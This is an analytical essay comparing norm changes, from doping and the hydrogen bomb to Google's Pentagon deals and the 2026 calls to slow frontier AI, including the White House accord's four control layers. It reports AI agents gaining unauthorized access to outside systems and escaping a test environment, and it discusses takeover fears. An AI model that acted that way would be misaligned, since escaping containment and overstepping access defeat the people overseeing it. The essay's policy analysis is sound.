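Google's employees tried again on 27 April 2026, when more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work (Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'*). The next day, Google was reported to have signed a classified agreement allowing "any lawful government purpose" (Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Hegseth had issued his order on contract terms only 16 weeks earlier.

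The money at stake had grown enormously. The first Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million. Suppose, for illustration, that each resignation costs a company $1 million in lost work and recruitment. Ten resignations would outweigh a $9 million contract, but it would take more than 200 to outweigh one worth $200 million. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," which would correspond to thousands of resignations. (Revenue is not profit, so the true numbers would be lower, but the contrast would remain.)

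Employees also had less leverage. In 2018 they could easily find work elsewhere, and Google had a tradition of encouraging dissent. Its parent company laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, and in 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. Such events make people less willing to join a protest. The risk of losing a job explains less about leading AI researchers, whom rivals were still eager to hire. But most of those rivals had signed similar agreements, so moving to one would no longer do much to distance a researcher from the Pentagon. Several DeepMind employees still resigned over military work in 2026.

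Some employees dissented openly, so fear of speaking out cannot be the whole explanation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the Pentagon deal from inside the company while senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Executives signed the deal knowing that many of their staff objected.

The industry's opinion of military work had also changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided a sympathetic example of a democracy defending itself with drones, and competition with China made abstaining look dangerous. The best evidence of this shift is Amodei's own statement, in which he calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and boasts of Anthropic's early work on classified networks. The Google employees of 2018 wanted no part in "the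 business of war," but eight years later Anthropic, the company that resisted the Pentagon most strongly, was objecting to only two uses.

OpenAI loosened its policy two years before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Google dropped its pledge a year before it, so his threats cannot explain either decision. Commercial opportunity and rivalry with China are more plausible reasons, although Google acted about two weeks after Trump returned to office and may have anticipated what the new administration wanted. The threats mattered more in 2026. The Pentagon had accepted the loss of a contractor in 2018, but now it was prepared to punish one as a warning to others. Each company that accepted the Pentagon's terms made it easier to punish one that refused, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

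Part of the old norm survives, since companies still feel obliged to explain their decisions. OpenAI published its red lines alongside its contract, and Turner recounts Hassabis insisting that Google's principles "haven't changed." Anthropic has kept its two limits and still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, the most any company has raised that way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with enough private customers can evidently survive refusing the Pentagon. But Anthropic's refusal restricts only its own models, and the Pentagon now has agreements with eight other companies.

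## Calls to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, people have argued about how fast companies should improve AI models, a separate question from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over what customers may do with them. For most of that time, the demand for a slowdown came from outside the leading companies. In September 2026, several of their chief executives took up a milder version of it within days of one another.

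### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, outsiders would be able to verify the pause, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

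No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that safety deserved more care but thought the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the industry was right to refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that nobody could have made good use of the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

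That is a reasonable point about research on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. But the letter had also proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the six months to agree on shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. Companies could have started this work with weak models. Six of them did not promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators until September 2026, three and a half years after the letter.

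OpenAI was open to a slowdown in principle. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might collectively agree to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. The proposal was for much more capable systems, and OpenAI considered the risks of existing models comparable to those of other internet technologies. That month, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Industry leaders accepted that the danger was real and that they might have to slow down one day, but they disagreed with the letter's timing.

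In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a short statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The statement called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Its signers ranged from Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

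### What changed over the summer

During the summer of 2026 several leading companies disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests.

Some executives had started to change their positions before the public argument began in September. In June, Amodei argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough for some risks, according to Business Standard. In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to a second Business Standard article. Musk told The Economist that month that competitors should review one another's models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, ABC News reported on 18 August (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

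So the first restraint came weeks before anyone asked the whole industry for it, and it was brief. OpenAI launched its most capable model yet sixteen days after that report.

### From the Astra launch to Amodei's essay

OpenAI launched the model, called Astra, on 3 September. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era," referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work. According to a Reuters reconstruction in the Cyprus Mail, the company had admitted moments earlier that it was becoming less able to control or even monitor its systems. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, but it went ahead with the launch despite its remaining concerns.

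On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress would continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He thought the industry would have to make its safeguards keep pace with that acceleration or coordinate to slow down.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned. In a series of posts, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." The posts spread far beyond the people who usually follow AI safety. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, had left about a week before Coxon with a similar complaint but attracted much less notice. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, added publicly that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill everyone.

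The resignation was an unusual focusing event because nobody had died and Coxon revealed no new accident. People who had paid little attention to the companies' own warnings now saw Coxon give up a job over them.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the summer's incidents. They had done little damage, but he feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

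By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to giving such evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies and governments to act too, and a global arrangement would need China's participation.

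Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. Anthropic had probably already been preparing the essay's promise to let outsiders work inside the company, since that is hard to arrange in four days. Coxon's resignation may have affected the essay's timing more than its content.

### Who agreed and who did not

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis thought the essay pointed to the right path, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

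These endorsements committed the three men to different things. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk backed the argument without naming any policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not address the problem that had alarmed Amodei, because the summer's incidents happened during testing, and withholding a model from customers does not contain it inside the company.

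Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, rejected the idea of a pause and argued that more powerful systems were essential to progress. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted each laboratory to set its own pace. He argued that companies already have a strong reason to prevent harm because they face heavy liability if their models cause it. That argument holds for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can pay for. Amodei worried about damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and a company that cannot pay for a disaster of that size has too little reason to avoid it.

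President Trump was the most hostile, calling the alarm about AI a "hoax," saying a slowdown would only help China, and declaring that "whoever wins AI wins." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

In September 2026 the most powerful politician involved was pushing against stricter rules for AI, whereas French ministers and American senators had pushed cyclists and baseball players toward stricter rules. Congress had made little progress on AI bills. The pressure for restraint came from employees, journalists and the companies' own incident reports.

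OpenAI paused training again later that month. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* on 26 September that agents had escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend, despite improvements the company had made over the summer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", so the title does not refer to the systems that the 2025 statement proposed prohibiting. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

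The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, its members met the companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set on 3 December |
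|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
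| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and oversee repairs | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Each layer is supposed to catch failures in the one before it. If engineers overlook a model's attempt to get into another company's network, the internal team should find that the monitoring failed. If that team is under pressure to keep quiet, the outside auditor can still report to directors. How well this works depends on how freely the auditor can investigate and whether the directors are willing to delay a product.

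The accord leaves both to the companies. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, and it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, told AI companies to police themselves. The text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but this is at most a weak threat.

The accord also contains nothing about slowing down, so a company could carry out all four layers and still improve its models as fast as it could. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Zuckerberg, whose position is close to this, welcomed the accord as a significant step, and Amodei called it "a start."

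Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on the same day OpenAI introduced a range of products that let AI work more independently. Halfway through Altman's speech, *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the summer's incidents. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

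### The essays of 30 November

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, asked for legislation, and announced some things that Anthropic would do alone.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and that it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS) reports that he promised to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory,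 and that smaller research projects continued in the meantime.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research may go ahead. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, and suggests that a law might start with one of 60 to 90 days.

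A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a wait could matter. Suppose a company needs T days to get from one frontier model to the next, and that all the work toward the next model has to stop during a wait of w days. Each generation then takes T + w days, and the pace falls by

w / (T + w).

If a company takes 120 days between model generations, a 14-day wait slows it by about 10 percent, a 60-day wait by 33 percent and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. These are upper limits, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The same wait has a larger effect when generations are closer together. At 30 days apart, even a 14-day wait would cut the pace by almost a third. The waiting period therefore has a weak effect now, but would have a stronger one if AI shortened the time between generations, which is the situation that worries Amodei most.

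A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, instead of limits based on time. They argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if nobody understood what it was doing. Developers could raise the limits in steps, after showing each time that their safeguards were adequate. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does.

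OpenAI needs a way to measure these steps. It suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own progress even though the information is commercially sensitive.

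Perplexity is useful because a company can track it while a model is still in training. It would be difficult to base an industry rule on it because, as Pachocki acknowledges, laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Because perplexity measures prediction, a limit "relative to people" would also need a way to convert a score into a comparison between a model and a person at research or persuasion. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

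The essay also says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost." OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed to keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

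### Whether the public or the insiders moved

A large majority of Americans already favored slower AI development in 2023. In August of that year, the AI Policy Institute, a group that supports regulation, published a YouGov survey of about 1,000 voters in which 72 percent preferred to slow down AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. The group's position may have influenced the question, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing caution, but a ratio of nine to one is hard to attribute to wording.

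The Pew Research Center has the more useful series, because it asked much larger samples the same question over several years. The share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still 50 percent in June 2025. People can be concerned about AI for reasons unrelated to its speed, such as jobs or cheating in schools, so Pew's figures are not directly comparable with the 72 percent. They do suggest that concern rose around the time ChatGPT became popular and has changed little since.

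All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether Americans became more worried that summer. But the public already favored slowing down in 2023, so executives could feel pressure in 2026 once people started paying attention, even if opinions had not changed. Coxon's posts helped draw that attention.

The change among insiders is harder to explain. The leaders of AI companies may have learned something new. Amodei, for example, attributes his change of mind to specific evidence that did not exist in 2023. Another possibility is that many people in the industry had long been worried and began to say so when it became safer, which would mean that some preference falsification had ended.

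Pachocki and Hassabis had each raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown before Amodei's essay, so they were not simply following him. Altman said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks, though he said so only after the essay had made the idea respectable. Two staff members, Coxon and Benton, spoke out as they left, which suggests they thought it would be difficult to speak out and stay. Reuters' sources at both companies described growing private unease. But Hubinger kept his job while saying publicly that AI could kill everyone, so Anthropic employees were hardly forbidden to discuss the danger itself.

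The written record from 2023 suggests that the executives had not been hiding their fear of AI, since they had signed a statement about extinction. But they had not said that their own companies should slow down now, and each had a good reason not to say it first, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. Once Amodei had said it, Altman could agree at much less risk. This looks more like Granovetter's thresholds than a change of belief, and it helps explain why agreement came so quickly after more than three years without it.

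### What the companies did

Public condemnation came within days. Amodei's essay appeared nine days after the launch of Astra, and his main competitors agreed with him almost at once. The voluntary rule came 17 days after the essay, but it covered checking models rather than slowing progress, which the essay had asked for. The record on whether conduct changed is mixed.

Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. It reported gains in coding, reasoning and image understanding. Amodei says the company postponed the general release of some other advanced models that did not meet its standards and restricted the internal use of another.

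Releases are a poor test of whether companies have slowed down over so short a period, because companies sell models some time after training them. Anthropic had evidently pre-trained the November models before it put off the next one. Any effect of the postponement should show up in 2027. An autumn with few releases would not have proved that anyone had slowed down either, since a company can keep a model for its own researchers.

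The growth of the models' abilities is a better measure, and by that measure Anthropic was still speeding up when it announced its delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and cited AI's help with development as one cause. In October Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits, and on 30 November it disclosed that unreleased models had helped find a new algorithm relevant to encryption.

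A six-week delay is a real setback in this industry, though not an enormous one. Amodei points out that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If a rival is three months behind and keeps working at full speed, a six-week delay loses about half of the lead. But the rival may use the time badly, and Anthropic's smaller research projects will make up some of the loss.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to assess. It paused training in August and again in September, and Brockman said it had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These interruptions were larger than anything the companies did after the 2023 letter. However, both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems. Pausing after such failures is responsible, but it does not amount to agreeing to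 develop AI more slowly.

Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. OpenAI has described the cost of its pause without giving a figure. Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

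### Whose interests the calls served

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The accusation resurfaced in September 2026 with stronger evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very concerned about the pace of AI, but not enough to delay the share sale.

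Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November and announced its training delay 11 days later. Amodei had also written that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. A reader who distrusts him can take this to mean that the leading company would keep its lead.

Whether a slowdown would favor the leading company depends on the kind of limit. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, their order would stay the same and the leader would face less pressure from rivals. If a law instead stopped any model above a certain level of capability until its developer had proved that its safeguards worked, companies below that level could keep catching up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers the second kind. That weakens the charge that a slowdown would serve Anthropic's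 interests, although Anthropic could still afford compulsory audits more easily than a small company could.

UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while this argument is taking place in front of a public already suspicious of the industry. His point holds for the essays but is less reassuring about legislation, because lobbyists can settle the details of a bill in private after a public campaign for it.

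Amodei's own answer is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of safety, and that being in front lets it pull other companies toward better practices. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in it. The training delay and the transfer of staff also cost something, which counts against the view that the warnings are only marketing. Anthropic even warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." (Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so this proves less than it seems to.)

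The evidence fits a mixture of self-interest and sincerity. Anthropic has accepted delays of weeks, and has asked for a law before accepting any that might lose it first place. A company that believed everything in Amodei's essays and also wanted to win would probably do the same. Whatever Anthropic's motives, Karpf's practical conclusion holds that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and Amodei agrees. Karpf notes that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares his embedded evaluators, have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

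Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in getting other companies to compete to adopt them when that competition also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that objection would disappear if every country and company took part. His other objections include the delay to medical benefits. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether these would be enough for him to oppose a universal pause.

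## What the cases have in common and where they differ

This table gives the time from the focusing event to each of three later developments: open condemnation by leading voices, a formal rule, and a change in conduct.

| Case | Focusing event | Who applied pressure, and how | Condemnation | Rule | Changed conduct | Checks | Did the norm hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doping | Festina arrest, July 1998 | French police, by raids; governments, by demanding an independent agency | Decades earlier | 16 months (WADA) | No clear fall | Drug tests, police searches, later blood records | In what people say; many athletes still dope |
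| Baseball steroids | Caminiti's confession, June 2002 | Congress, by threatening laws | Years earlier, by a few players | Under 3 months (first tests agreed) | About 2 years | Random drug tests | Mostly, though some players switched to drugs the tests missed |
| Recombinant DNA | None; scientists' public letter, July 1974 | Leading biologists, by appeal; later NIH, through grants | The letter itself | 23 months | At once | Published methods, then grant conditions | Yes, with looser rules from 1979 |
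| Biological weapons | Sheep deaths in Utah, March 1968 | Congress, journalists, scientists and allies, by publicity and diplomacy | About a year | 20 months (Nixon's order) | 3 to 5 years in the United States | None | In the United States; the Soviet Union broke the treaty |
| German nuclear power | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Protesters and voters, just before state elections | 1 day | 111 days | 4 days | Anyone can see whether a reactor runs | Yes |
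| Military AI at Google | News of Project Maven, March 2018 | Employees, by petition and resignation | Weeks | About 3 months | About a year | None by outsiders | No; Google dropped its pledge in 2025 |
| Frontier AI | Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Employees and journalists, by publicity | 4 days | 3 weeks (voluntary, and not about speed) | Too early to tell | Outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Too early to tell |

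The baseball row shows how much judgment goes into these figures. It starts with Ken Caminiti's confession in June 2002. The owners and the players' union agreed on testing less than three months later, and the share of positive tests had fallen by 2004, about two years after the confession. But if the row started with the bottle in Mark McGwire's locker in August 1998, the agreement on testing would have taken four years and the 50-game suspension more than seven. The starting date matters even more for doping, where WADA was founded 16 months after the Festina arrest but 39 years after Knud Enemark Jensen's death.

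Almost any rule change looks fast when measured from the last scandal before it. If embarrassing stories about a sport appeared every six months and had no effect on its rules, a rule change would still come, on average, three months after the latest story, which is about what happened in baseball. The Senate hearing that followed within weeks is better evidence that Caminiti mattered. Germany's four days are much harder to attribute to chance, because Chernobyl and Fukushima were 25 years apart.

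### Old doubts and ready proposals

In five of the seven cases, people had objected for years before the event. The exceptions were recombinant DNA research, which was too new to have drawn years of objections, and Maven, which Google's employees protested within weeks of the news about it. An event probably has more effect where doubts already exist. But doubts can last for decades without changing anything, so they don't help much in predicting when a norm will change. Boston fans were jeering José Canseco about steroids 14 years before major league players agreed to testing.

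Having a proposal ready seems to matter more for speed. Germany could return to its phase-out law of 2002. Governments went to Lausanne in 1999 with a plan for an independent anti-doping agency. The biologists of 1974 had no rules to adopt, and 23 months passed between their letter and the NIH guidelines. Those guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

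A ready proposal can also lead to a rule about something other than what alarmed people. Nerve gas killed the sheep in Utah, but the treaty Britain had drafted covered biological weapons. The White House accord left out the pace of AI development, perhaps because there was no agreed way to measure or limit it, whereas companies already knew what an outside audit was.

### Threats, and how many people there are to persuade

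French police could arrest team doctors, Congress could repeal baseball's antitrust exemption, and German voters could vote out a state government, which they did. Nixon faced no comparable threat, only some political damage.

The 1974 letter and the Maven protest are the exceptions. Neither the biologists nor Google's employees had much power to punish anyone, yet both got results within months. NIH made compliance with the biologists' agreement a condition of its grants while the agreement still held, but nobody with comparable power enforced Google's pledge. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a credible threat is less necessary for starting a change than for keeping it. Microsoft's refusal to sell facial recognition to American police has lasted without a law requiring it, but Microsoft had no such sales to lose.

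Having few people to persuade also helps. Nixon could decide alone, and baseball had one commissioner and one union, while thousands of athletes in dozens of countries decide for themselves whether to dope. Still, what each party gains by holding out can matter more than the number of parties. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, yet for three years none wanted to slow down first. Cheating by one country, the Soviet Union, was enough to defeat the purpose of the germ weapons treaty.

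### When conduct follows the rule

Behavior often changes long after the rules do. Doping was still common in elite athletics more than forty years after the Olympic ban, and baseball prohibited steroids twelve years before it began testing major league players for them.

In Germany and among the biologists, though, conduct changed before there was a binding rule. Six days before it published its principles, Google decided to let its Maven contract lapse. In all three cases a breach would have been hard to hide. A running reactor is obvious, biologists want to publish their experiments, and thousands of Google employees were watching for another contract like Maven. By contrast, an athlete can inject a drug in a hotel room, and a government can disguise a weapons plant as a vaccine company.

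How much people have to give up also matters. The biologists gave up a few months of some experiments, whereas a cyclist who refused to dope in the 1990s might have given up a career. When people stop before any rule forces them to, they may have done so only because the practice was easy to give up.

### The selection problem

All seven cases are on the list because a norm changed, or at least seemed to. This makes it easy to mistake a condition they share for a cause of the change.

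Suppose critics attack 100 practices, 80 of which people had already doubted for years, and ten of the 100 are eventually abandoned. If long-standing doubts make no difference, about eight of those ten will have had them. Someone who studies only the ten will report that long-standing doubts preceded change in 80 percent of cases. That figure isn't evidence that the doubts contributed to the change, because about 72 of the other 90 practices, also 80 percent, had them too.

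The remedy is to look at attempts that had many of the same advantages and went otherwise.

### The hydrogen bomb

In the fall of 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight panel members present, including the chair, J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years and saw no technical limit to its power.

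Six members wanted the country to promise unconditionally not to build a bomb that "might become a weapon of genocide." Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other nations to join the promise, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. (None of them was a pacifist about atomic weapons. The same report asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield.)

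Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, told President Truman that three of the commission's five members, himself included, opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly and build the bomb if talks failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, objected that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, supporters of the bomb went further and thought that forgoing it meant choosing at best to become a second-class power and at worst to surrender.

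Truman sided with the hydrogen bomb's supporters on 31 January 1950, 93 days after the advisers' report. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) records that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955, although the six advisers had doubted that it would do so within a decade.

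The hydrogen bomb's opponents included eminent people, and they had a ready proposal, a rough means of verification and only Truman to persuade, but nobody who could punish him for going ahead. The argument took place in secret until shortly before the decision, so the public could hardly take part. Congress pushed for the bomb. Members of its atomic energy committee had returned from the laboratories eager to start, and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the bomb publicly two days before Truman's announcement, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

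In 1949 Oppenheimer's panel argued that the hydrogen bomb would add little because atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but this failed to persuade Truman. In 1969 Nixon's staff said much the same about germ weapons, and Nixon agreed. Officials' views of the rival seem to explain much of the difference. In 1969 the staff knew of no country that considered germ weapons important to its security. In 1949 the Soviet Union had just shown that it could build an atomic bomb, and the commissioners expected it to need about as long as the United States to develop a hydrogen bomb. Nixon might have found it much harder to give up the American germ program if he had known how large the Soviet one would become.

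### The gain-of-function pause

Controversial gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two groups made headlines in 2012 by enabling H5N1 bird flu to pass between ferrets through the air, and that a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed.

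On 17 October 2014 the government went further and stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists with other funding to pause such work voluntarily. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, traces the decision to a series of safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The decision surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

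The U.S. Government (2014) expected to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but its pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three, until 19 December 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains that the health department would from then on review the riskiest proposals before NIH decided whether to fund them.

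On 5 May 2025, the day before a newer policy was due to take effect, the White House issued an executive order to replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write new rules. The office missed the deadline. A former NIH adviser who had reviewed the drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

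The rules appeared on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. These are the rules that prohibit funding for mirror bacteria. The U.S. government now refuses to fund any experiment with a substantial risk of making a pathogen more dangerous if that could seriously harm society. A new outside board reviews borderline projects, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants said the rules did not cover. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for five years.

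In late November 2026 this system was not yet fully in operation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects it has already flagged on hold until the agency issues its own requirements, which were due in mid-November, though another passage allows until mid-January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, included an NIH notice of 16 November but still described the flagged projects as paused.

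The gain-of-function case involved known accidents, a powerful funder and laboratories that depended on its money, but the scientists disagreed. In 2014 the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news." In 2026 the American Society for Microbiology objected that the new policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. In twelve years the same flu experiment could have been fundable, then paused, then fundable after a review, then prohibited. Political pressure changed the rule each time, but there is little sign that it led microbiologists to agree on what is acceptable. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had asked for their own pause and agreed within seven months on how to end it.

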